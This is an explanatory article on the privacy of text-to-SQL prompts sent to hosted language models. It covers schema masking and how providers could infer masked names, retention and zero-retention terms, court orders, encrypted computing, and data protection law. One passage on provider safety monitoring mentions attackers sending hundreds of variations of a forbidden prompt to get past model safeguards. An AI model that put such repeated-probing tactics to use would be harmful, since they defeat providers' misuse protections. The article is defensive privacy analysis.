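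These scores weight all words equally, so hiding "height" counts as much as hiding "HIV". The attacker also had to recover the exact word, so a guess of "illness" for `diagnosis` counted as a failure, although the provider would learn nearly everything from it. However, BIRD is public, and GPT-4.1 may have been trained on its questions, which would have made its guesses more accurate than for a private database.

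### What the symbols leave visible

The hosted model needs data types to compare values and keys to join tables, so MaskSQL leaves both in the masked schema:

| Table | What the provider sees |
|---|---|
| T1 | C1 whole number (primary key), C2 text, C3 whole number, C4 text, C5 text |
| T2 | C6 whole number (primary key), C7 text, C8 text |
| T3 | C9 whole number (primary key), C10 link to T1, C11 link to T2, C12 date |

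T3 links the other two tables and has a date, so it probably records events that each involve one T1 and one T2. The events could be patients being admitted to hospitals, students enrolling at colleges or customers visiting shops. The question's remaining words ("how many", "did", "with", "as") hardly narrow it down. But a provider, unlike the attacker in the test, usually knows who pays for the account. If the customer is a hospital, the provider can easily guess that T1 holds patients and T3 holds admissions.

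A larger table can be recognisable from its column types alone. With five possible types, a table of 20 columns can have $5^{20}$ different sequences of types, or about 95 trillion. Real tables vary much less, since most columns hold text or numbers, but a long sequence can still identify a table. If the hospital uses a standard records package whose table definitions are public, the provider could compare them with the masked schema. In the published example, MaskSQL numbers the columns in their original order. Shuffling them first would have no drawback and would leave only 10,626 possible combinations of types for the 20 columns.

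The links between tables can also reveal what a table holds. If forty tables in a hospital database link to the same table, that table probably lists the patients. Filtering helps hide this pattern because each prompt shows only a few tables.

Comments and column descriptions have to go as well, because they would explain the symbols.

### Matching columns without readable names

Companies that merge their databases often have to match columns whose names and values make no sense to them. Kang and Naughton (2003), in *On Schema Matching with Opaque Column Names and Data Values*, proposed a way to do it without understanding either. Their method relies on how strongly the columns of a table depend on each other, which they measure by mutual information:

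$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of rows with the value $x$ in the first column, $p(y)$ is the share with $y$ in the second, and $p(x,y)$ is the share with both. The result is zero if the columns are unrelated. If each column splits evenly between two values and one always determines the other, the result is 1 bit. The formula uses only frequencies, so replacing every "positive" with "V2" does not change the result.

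The method first draws a graph for each table, with a point for every column and a line between each pair labeled with their mutual information. It then looks for the way to match the points in the two graphs that makes these values agree most closely. For example, diagnosis and treatment depend closely on each other in a hospital's records, so someone with a second hospital's table, with readable names, could look for a pair of masked columns that depend on each other to a similar degree.

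Kang and Naughton needed the data values in both tables to compute these numbers. A provider that receives only a masked schema doesn't have those values, so it can't run this attack. It could run the attack if a tool also sent many rows with each value replaced by a code. The coding would preserve the relationships between the columns, even though a vendor might regard such rows as anonymous.

### Why reusing symbols is risky

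If a tool uses the symbol C3 for `hiv_status` in every prompt, one mistake can reveal what C3 means in all of them. Suppose the local model correctly links "positive" to its column, so that it is replaced with V2, but misses "HIV status". The prompt then contains the words "HIV status" and a note that V2 is a value from column C3. The provider can work out what C3 means and apply that to every other prompt it has received from the hospital.

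At the rate measured for MaskSQL, a sensitive word has about a 39 per cent chance of going out unmasked. If each question were an independent trial, the chance that a column's name had slipped through at least once would be

$$1 - 0.6136^{3} \approx 0.77$$

after three questions about the column, and about 99 per cent after ten. The trials are not really independent, because a model that recognises "HIV status" once will probably do so again. But doctors also write "HIV+", "seropositive" and "the virus", and each new wording is another chance to miss.

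Fresh random symbols for each conversation would limit the damage. MaskSQL assigns its symbols after filtering the schema, so a column's number may change from one question to the next anyway. Within a conversation, the symbols have to stay the same, or the hosted model could not follow a question like "now split that by C12". Fresh symbols don't fully solve the problem, because a provider that can tell which prompts came from the same account can match their tables by column types and the links between tables, which do not change.

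Clues can also accumulate when every name is masked correctly. If a user asks for the average of C3, the provider can tell that C3 is a quantity and not a code. If the user compares C12 with "last winter", the provider can tell that C12 is a date and that the season matters to somebody. The user might then group T1 by C5 and ask for only the groups that grew. Each fact is trivial, but together they narrow down what the table could describe.

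The attack on MaskSQL gave GPT-4.1 one question at a time, so its failures are weak evidence of what a provider with months of prompts, the customer's name and a better model could infer. Differential privacy is proven to hold against every attacker. Abedini and colleagues offer no such proof for replacing names with symbols, and they list provable guarantees as future work. A proof would be hard to write because no formula captures everything a reader might infer from the remaining words.

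### Other ways to clean a prompt

If only the literal values are secret, the software can mask them and send the schema in plain text. *Ask Safely* (Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2025) does this for knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as a network of linked items. Its software extracts the stored values and replaces any that appear in the user's question. This is a good way to find patients' names, because the hospital's database contains a nearly complete list of them. But the matching ignores capitalization and is otherwise exact, so it would catch "Daniel Reyes" and miss "Danny Reyes" or a misspelling.

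They tested the software on questions about films. No sensitive value reached the hosted model, but those values were already marked in the test questions, so this doesn't show how well the software would find them. They then had GPT-5-mini guess the masked values. It got none right and mostly named famous people such as Tom Hanks. This is to be expected, since a question like "which films did X direct?" contains no clue to X. The result is good evidence for masking names in plain questions, but provides no evidence about descriptions such as "the senator who came in on Tuesday".

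Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot treat the schema as not sensitive. That would be reasonable for the hospital's three example tables, but not for a table called `planned_redundancies`, because the name alone suggests that layoffs are planned.

Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Prϵϵmpt*, offer a formal guarantee. Their system, Preempt, divides sensitive items into two kinds and treats them differently:

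- For a card number or a patient number, the model needs only the format. Preempt encrypts it into another number of the same length, and local software decrypts the number when it comes back.
- For an age or a salary, the size matters to the answer. Preempt adds random noise, so that the model receives a similar number.

The noise satisfies a version of differential privacy that protects close values more than distant ones. For two possible ages $x$ and $x'$ and any noisy result $y$,

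$$\Pr[M(x) = y] \le e^{\varepsilon |x - x'|} \cdot \Pr[M(x') = y].$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, any given noisy age is at most about 11 per cent more likely for a patient of 46 than for one of 47. It can be up to 20 times as likely for a patient of 46 as for one of 76. The provider therefore learns roughly how old the patient is but can't be sure of the exact age.

For the encrypted items, the guarantee takes the form of a game. An attacker chooses two prompts, receives the disguised version of one of them, and tries to tell which it was. The attacker's advantage is

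$$2 \Pr[\text{correct}] - 1,$$

which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for certainty. The two prompts must be the same in everything that the method admits to leaking. For software that blanks out the number in "My age is 26", the admitted leakage is the rest of the sentence. So the guarantee covers the hidden items and excludes the words around them, and it holds only if the software has found every sensitive item in the first place. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues leave clues from context to future work.

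Preempt worked well in tests on tasks that included translation and questions about long documents. It suits SQL less well. If the doctor asks for patients over 65 and the software sends 63, the query will return the wrong patients unless the software puts 65 back. If it does put 65 back, sending a plain symbol instead of 63 would have hidden more. Encryption is fine for patient numbers, but it is deterministic, so the same number always encrypts to the same value under one key, and the provider can tell when two questions concern the same patient.

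A stronger kind of encryption would let the provider run its model on a prompt it cannot read. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report that the best such techniques took more than 16 minutes to run BERT once, and BERT is a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards.

*PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) has a local model write a new prompt instead of masking the old one. The hosted model answers the new prompt, and the local model combines that answer with the user's original request. With an 8-billion-parameter local model and GPT-4o-mini as the hosted model, the final answers were as good as a hosted model's for 85.5 per cent of requests, and 7.5 per cent of the private details reached the provider.

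PAPILLON's 7.5 per cent isn't directly comparable with MaskSQL's 39 per cent. PAPILLON counted personal details such as names and employers, while MaskSQL's figure, under its full policy, also includes every reference to a table or column. Language models judged both the quality and the leaks in the PAPILLON test, and people agreed with the quality judgements only 65 to 71 per cent of the time. The test also covered only single requests, so it doesn't show what a provider could piece together from a conversation.

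The requests in that test were job applications, financial documents and emails. For SQL, the local model could send the provider a question such as how to count distinct rows across three linked tables with a condition on two of them, then apply the advice to the hospital's schema. The provider would receive no schema, not even a masked one. But the local model would have to do most of the query writing itself, and a model that can do that may not need the provider's help.

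### Running the whole task locally

Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model. If the hospital runs such a model on its own machines, no prompt reaches a provider, so nothing needs to be masked.

*How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) tested three families of open models on all 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set. The table shows Qwen2.5-Coder, released in 2024, which did better than the other family run on self-managed servers. Every model received only the names of tables and columns, the question and the benchmark's own hints.

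| Model size | One attempt | With error messages returned for repair |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 42.6% | 46.5% |
| 14 billion | 52.0% | 53.5% |
| 32 billion | 54.9% | 56.2% |

The largest of these models ran on a single data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Returning error messages to the model is safe here because it runs locally, but this can fix only queries that fail. Of the 32-billion-parameter model's remaining wrong answers, 95 per cent came from queries that ran without an error, so the doctor would see a plausible number and no warning.

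*UniQL* (Gao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested open and hosted models on the same questions, translated for 16 database systems. Its scoring was stricter than Beskorovainyi's, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

| Model | Available as | SQLite | Average of 16 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | hosted only | 59.8% | 54.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | hosted only | 59.8% | 52.1% |
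| GPT-5.1-codex | hosted only | 53.8% | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | open weights | 53.5% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | open weights | 53.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | open weights | 49.1% | 44.2% |

On SQLite, a 32-billion-parameter model that a hospital could run itself scored about 6 points below the best hosted model and level with GPT-5.1-codex. All the models scored low, partly because of the benchmark. Audits have found many mistakes in BIRD's reference answers, so the gaps between models are more informative than the scores themselves.

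The gap between proprietary and open models is wider on harder tasks. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 465 tasks using business databases, with reference queries that average 65 lines. Claude Opus 4.6 got 70.3 per cent right, and the best open model got 58.1 per cent. An organisation that runs its model locally therefore loses around 6 points of accuracy on BIRD's questions and 12 on these, and more if it can run only small models. Newer models of both kinds have appeared since.

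Rows can also reach a model in a newer way in those tasks, because the queries use functions such as `AI_SENTIMENT`, which pass a column's text to a language model on Snowflake's platform while the query runs. A customer that stores its data with Snowflake has already entrusted the rows to that company, but anyone who has promised that no language model will process them should still check whether generated queries can call such functions.

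Extra training on SQL can close much of the gap. Snowflake announced that its 32-billion-parameter model, Arctic-Text2SQL-R1, had reached the highest score on BIRD of any model, open or proprietary. Snowflake trained the model by rewarding it when its queries returned the right result. This lead may not carry over to a hospital's own tables, but the hospital could test that with a few dozen of its past questions.

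These results weaken the case for masking the whole schema. MaskSQL needs a capable local model, and with a 7-billion-parameter one it beat the best local method by 5 points. In Beskorovainyi's test, moving from 7 to 32 billion parameters added 12 points. The comparison is indirect, because the two tests used different questions and a better local model would improve MaskSQL too. Still, a hospital that can afford the larger machine would probably get similar accuracy by keeping everything in-house, without sending four in ten sensitive words to a provider. Masking only the literals is still worthwhile for anyone who uses a hosted model.

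Using an open-weight model protects the prompt only if the hospital controls the computer the model runs on. Beskorovainyi also ran the 32-billion-parameter model through an outside hosting service, where it scored almost the same as on a self-managed server. The hosting service receives every question and the full schema, as the maker of a closed model would.

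## What the provider keeps and who can obtain it

A provider can combine the three questions that hinted at layoffs only if it still has the first when the third arrives. Any later inferences from a customer's prompts therefore depend on retention rules, which vary with the company, the model and the features a tool uses.

### Ordinary business accounts

Database tools usually reach a hosted model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The companies that run these APIs keep prompts for a while to look for misuse. OpenAI stores them in abuse monitoring logs, which can contain prompts, replies and the results of automated classifiers. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* lists its retention periods. Google's *Abuse monitoring* covers programmers who use its Developer API, and other policies cover its cloud customers.

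| Service | Terms as of | Normal storage of prompts and replies | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 6 November 2026 | up to 30 days | longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| Anthropic API | 8 June 2026 | up to 30 days | up to 2 years if a classifier flags them |
| Gemini Developer API | 13 February 2026 | 55 days | none listed |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | 23 November 2026 | no routine abuse log | up to 90 days for prompts under investigation |
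| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" from OpenAI and Anthropic | 23 November 2026 | up to 30 days | some approved projects are exempt |

Anthropic's documents are slightly inconsistent about retention. *API and data retention*, as of 4 December 2026, states that Anthropic does not retain prompts and outputs by default, except for its most capable models, but this may refer only to what individual features store. A customer without a special agreement should assume that Anthropic keeps both for 30 days.

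If a conversation is flagged, Anthropic keeps the classifier's scores for up to seven years, long after it has deleted the conversation. Classifiers also make mistakes, and a laboratory whose tables concern dangerous pathogens seems more likely to be flagged than a retailer.

Provider staff can read some of the data that is kept. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, OpenAI's 2026 policy allows authorised employees in certain roles and specialised contractors to access it. At Google, authorised employees may assess flagged prompts, but cloud customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default from the logging and review that apply to most Google models.

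None of the three companies trains its models on paying API customers' prompts without permission. OpenAI has promised this since 1 March 2023. Google's promise covers only paid use, under its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in effect since 23 March. Google uses prompts from unpaid use to improve its products, and human reviewers may read them, unless the user is in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. An analyst who tries out a schema on a free account may therefore disclose it on much worse terms than the company negotiated. The same terms forbid use in clinical practice, so a hospital would have to check whether its doctors' questions fall under that ban.

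As of 1 November 2026, paying customers could also get up to half off some models by letting Google use their data, according to Google's *Data logging and sharing*. The same document describes a second set of logs, which belong to the customer. Google turns these on by default for ordinary calls in projects created since 26 October 2026 and keeps them for up to 55 days unless the customer chooses a shorter period. A programmer who starts a new project may not realise they exist.

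### What "zero data retention" leaves out

Some customers can get zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider doesn't store prompts or replies after answering. OpenAI and Anthropic both require approval for it, and both list exceptions, several of which could easily apply to a database tool.

Features that need storage are the most common exception. As of 6 November 2026, OpenAI's ZDR did not cover uploaded files, batches of requests or saved conversations, some of which it keeps until the customer deletes them. As of 4 December, Anthropic's did not cover its hosted code execution or its batch service, which keeps data for 29 days. Anthropic generally doesn't block these features for a ZDR customer, so a programmer can use one without any warning that the agreement doesn't cover it. On accounts set up for American health data, however, most requests that use an uncovered feature fail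 with an error.

Caches that speed up repeated prompts are another exception, and they may hold a schema. For up to 24 hours, OpenAI may keep the numbers its model computed from a prompt, encrypted, on the machines that run the model. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, as of 30 October 2026, gives the same limit and says that for some models the cache can overflow from memory into durable storage. Customers can turn that off.

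The format specified for a reply can also contain database names. If a tool has the model fill in a short form instead of writing SQL freely, it enforces the form by sending a JSON schema that describes the permitted fields and values. This is separate from the database's schema, but it may list the database's columns as permitted values. Anthropic caches JSON schemas for up to 24 hours after their last use, separately from the conversation and without the same protections for health data, so it forbids customers to put patient information in the field names or permitted values. A form that listed the hospital's patients as choices would break this rule, although the same names could lawfully appear in the prompt under the right contract. OpenAI classes such schemas as "system data", which it may store outside the customer's chosen region.

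Providers keep some records even under zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. Anthropic still keeps safety classifier results for ZDR customers, and if its systems flag a conversation, it may keep the text for up to two years. Google handles usage details, such as IP addresses and prompt length, under separate terms. But as of 15 May 2026, it promises to remove IP addresses and account identifiers from the abuse logs of approved ZDR projects. None of these agreements covers copies of prompts that the tool's own vendor may have logged before sending them to the provider.

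### Storage for safety monitoring

In 2026 the strongest models became harder to use without storage. On 9 June, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its Mythos and Fable models, even for customers who previously had ZDR (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*, 2026). Anthropic's reason is that some attacks can be detected only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt. For customers who previously had ZDR, staff cannot read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access.

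This monitoring looks for misuse such as cyberattacks, but it needs the same kind of linked history that hinted at the layoffs.

OpenAI responded on 19 August with *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' approaches the same day. OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, keeps the history on infrastructure that the customer controls. Automated checks search it for misuse, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report them.

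In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar system, in which alerts go to the customer and no Anthropic employee has to review anything. According to *Covered Models*, as of 24 November, Anthropic also offers eligible customers zero data retention on the Fable models for internal use until they can move to the new system.

These designs greatly reduce what the provider's staff can see, but they leave the customer with an archive of its own prompts, which an intruder could steal or a court could order the customer to produce. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) from particular customers for particular models, with written notice. In one form of withdrawal, OpenAI keeps the content encrypted and closed to human review unless the law requires it. In another, its staff may read content that the classifiers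 flag.

### The New York Times order

A court can suspend a provider's deletion schedule. In May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a federal court in New York ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to The Decoder, the order affected users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. It did not affect ZDR customers because, OpenAI explained, the company had no logs of theirs to preserve. The court also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise.

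OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an order the judge signed on 9 October, according to TechRound. The law firm Duane Morris notes in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside. Willison (2025) adds in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that the company also had to keep data on accounts the newspaper had flagged.

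For an ordinary API customer, SQL written between roughly mid-April and late August 2025 therefore came due for deletion while the order was in force. The order concerned outputs, but a query contains the table names, column names and any patient's name that the doctor typed.

The order required OpenAI to preserve the logs but did not give the newspaper access to them. In a separate dispute, a district judge in January 2026 upheld an order for OpenAI to give the news organisations suing it a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI had told its business customers that the sample did not include their conversations or API data.

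### The Mixpanel incident

The theft that OpenAI disclosed on 26 November 2025 involved no prompts. An attacker had broken into Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI used to measure visits to its API website, and copied a file about API customers. According to OpenAI's notice, the file could include:

- the name and email address on the account
- an approximate location, such as a city
- the browser, operating system and referring website
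- user or organisation identification numbers.

OpenAI reported that the attacker did not get prompts, replies, records of API use, passwords, API keys or payment details. It stopped using Mixpanel and warned customers to expect fraudulent emails.

The file could have shown that a hospital was an OpenAI customer and which of its employees managed the account. Someone could use this to write a convincing message asking for the API key. ZDR would not have protected this data, because it covers the content of requests and the data came from visits to a website.

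### Encrypted memory and attestation

Retention rules are a company's promises about what it will do with text it can read, whereas confidential computing is designed to prevent the company from reading the text at all.

Encryption normally protects a prompt on the network and on disk, but the server has to decrypt it before the model can process it. An administrator with enough access could then copy it from memory. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts a protected program's memory and keeps the key inside the chip, so the rest of the machine and its operators can access only encrypted data. Nvidia's data-centre graphics chips have had a protected mode since the H100 generation, which makes this practical for large models.

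The customer also needs to know that the server at the other end really works this way. Attestation provides evidence of that:

1. As the protected program starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it loads.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key that its manufacturer has certified.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.
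4. If they match, it encrypts the prompt so that only that program can open it.

The provider's administrators and the owner of the data centre then can't read the schema or the question, but they can still see which account sent the request, when it arrived and how large it was. The protected program reads everything, and its code may write prompts to a log. Attestation would still succeed in that case, because it only confirms which program is running. The fingerprint is therefore useful only if the customer, or someone the customer trusts, has inspected the code behind it.

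Physical access is a further weakness. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that places a device costing under $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including keys used for attestation. A remote hacker could not do this, but the provider, or the company it rents servers from, has the necessary access.

In 2026 this was still mostly unavailable for the best-known models. Tetali, who leads work on private infrastructure at OpenAI, called it "an open area of exploration" in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google API terms described above limit storage and access but do not offer customers attestation of the server that runs the model. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute use related methods, but for features on those companies' own devices, so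 they don't help a hospital's database tool. By the end of 2025, smaller companies, including Tinfoil and Edgeless Systems, were selling attested access to open-weight models. For a hospital that can't run such a model itself, attested access is a better choice than an ordinary hosting service.

### When a schema or question is personal data

European data protection law applies only to personal data, which the GDPR defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person is identifiable if someone could identify them by any means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, time and available technology. Statisticians similarly consider an attacker's background knowledge, but the legal test excludes far-fetched attacks.

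The test gives different answers for different parts of a prompt:

| Part of the prompt | Personal data for the hospital? | For the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| The column name `hiv_status` | No | No |
| A comment, "Status wrong for pid 40211" | Yes | Only if it can find out who that is |
| A question about Daniel Reyes's HIV drugs | Yes | Yes |
| The same question about "patient X" | Yes, if it can link X to Reyes | Only if it can find out who that is |
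| The doctor's name attached to the request | Yes | Yes |

The third column follows from *EDPS v SRB*, a ruling by the EU Court of Justice on 4 September 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, invited the bank's shareholders and creditors to comment. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the list linking codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor found that the agency should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

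The Court held that coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone who receives it, since that depends on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people. But it also held that an organisation must inform people when it collects their data, and that this duty depends on whether the organisation itself can identify them. The fact that Deloitte had only codes therefore did not exempt the agency from that duty. The case arose under the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data the same way as the GDPR.

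Under the ruling, the GDPR may not apply to a masked prompt once the provider has it, but the hospital must still tell patients what kinds of companies receive their data. The masking would have to remove identifying descriptions, such as "the senator who came in on Tuesday", as well as names.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of this idea into the GDPR. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if someone else does. The EU's data protection authorities opposed the change in February 2026, arguing that it went beyond the Court's ruling and would narrow the definition of personal data. The change can take effect only if Parliament and the member states adopt it, so a company would need to check that the narrower definition is in force before relying on it.

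### Health information in the United States

The American health-privacy law HIPAA has a more mechanical test. It protects individually identifiable health information held by healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that work for them. Data falls outside the rules if the organisation removes 18 listed kinds of identifier and doesn't know of any way to identify someone from what remains, or if a qualified expert certifies that the risk of identification is very small.

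A bare schema contains none of the 18 listed identifiers. Other parts of a prompt can contain identifiers a developer might not expect, because the list covers not only names but also admission dates more precise than a year, patient numbers and ages over 89. The question "Which drugs did the patient admitted on 12 November receive for HIV?" names nobody, but its admission date is a listed identifier. A column description that gives the maximum age as 109 also contains one.

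A hospital may still send such prompts if the provider signs a business associate agreement, a contract that makes the provider responsible for protecting the data. OpenAI and Anthropic offer these agreements for some services. Anthropic doesn't also require ZDR, since HIPAA permits storage with suitable safeguards. Encryption alone doesn't remove the need for the contract. Under the US health department's guidance on cloud services, a company that stores encrypted patient data is a business associate even if it has no key. A hospital using confidential computing would probably need the contract too.

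HIPAA also does not cover many sensitive databases. For example, it usually does not cover a retailer's table of customers who buy pregnancy tests, because the retailer is not providing healthcare by selling the tests.

### Lawful transfers and trade secrets

Privacy rules such as the GDPR and HIPAA protect information about identifiable people. The table name `planned_redundancies` identifies nobody, so they don't stop a company from sending it anywhere. A compliance officer applying these rules could correctly approve a prompt that reveals the layoffs to the provider.

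Trade secret law is closer to what the company cares about. In both the EU and the United States, it protects information only if the information is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The Illinois ruling that a city could withhold its schema concerned public records, so it doesn't settle whether a company's schema meets this test. A list of ordinary columns probably wouldn't, but the structure of a database used to price insurance in an unusual way might.

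A company can normally send a trade secret to a provider that has promised confidentiality without losing legal protection, just as it can show the secret to its lawyers. Sending it without such a promise can destroy that protection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court wrote that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right. If an employee pastes the insurer's schema into a free service whose terms warn against submitting confidential material, a future opponent in court would have a good argument that the schema is no longer a trade secret.

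Even with the right contract, the provider has received the information. If the provider misuses it, the insurer can sue, but only after finding out, and a competitor that has already copied the pricing method would still know it.
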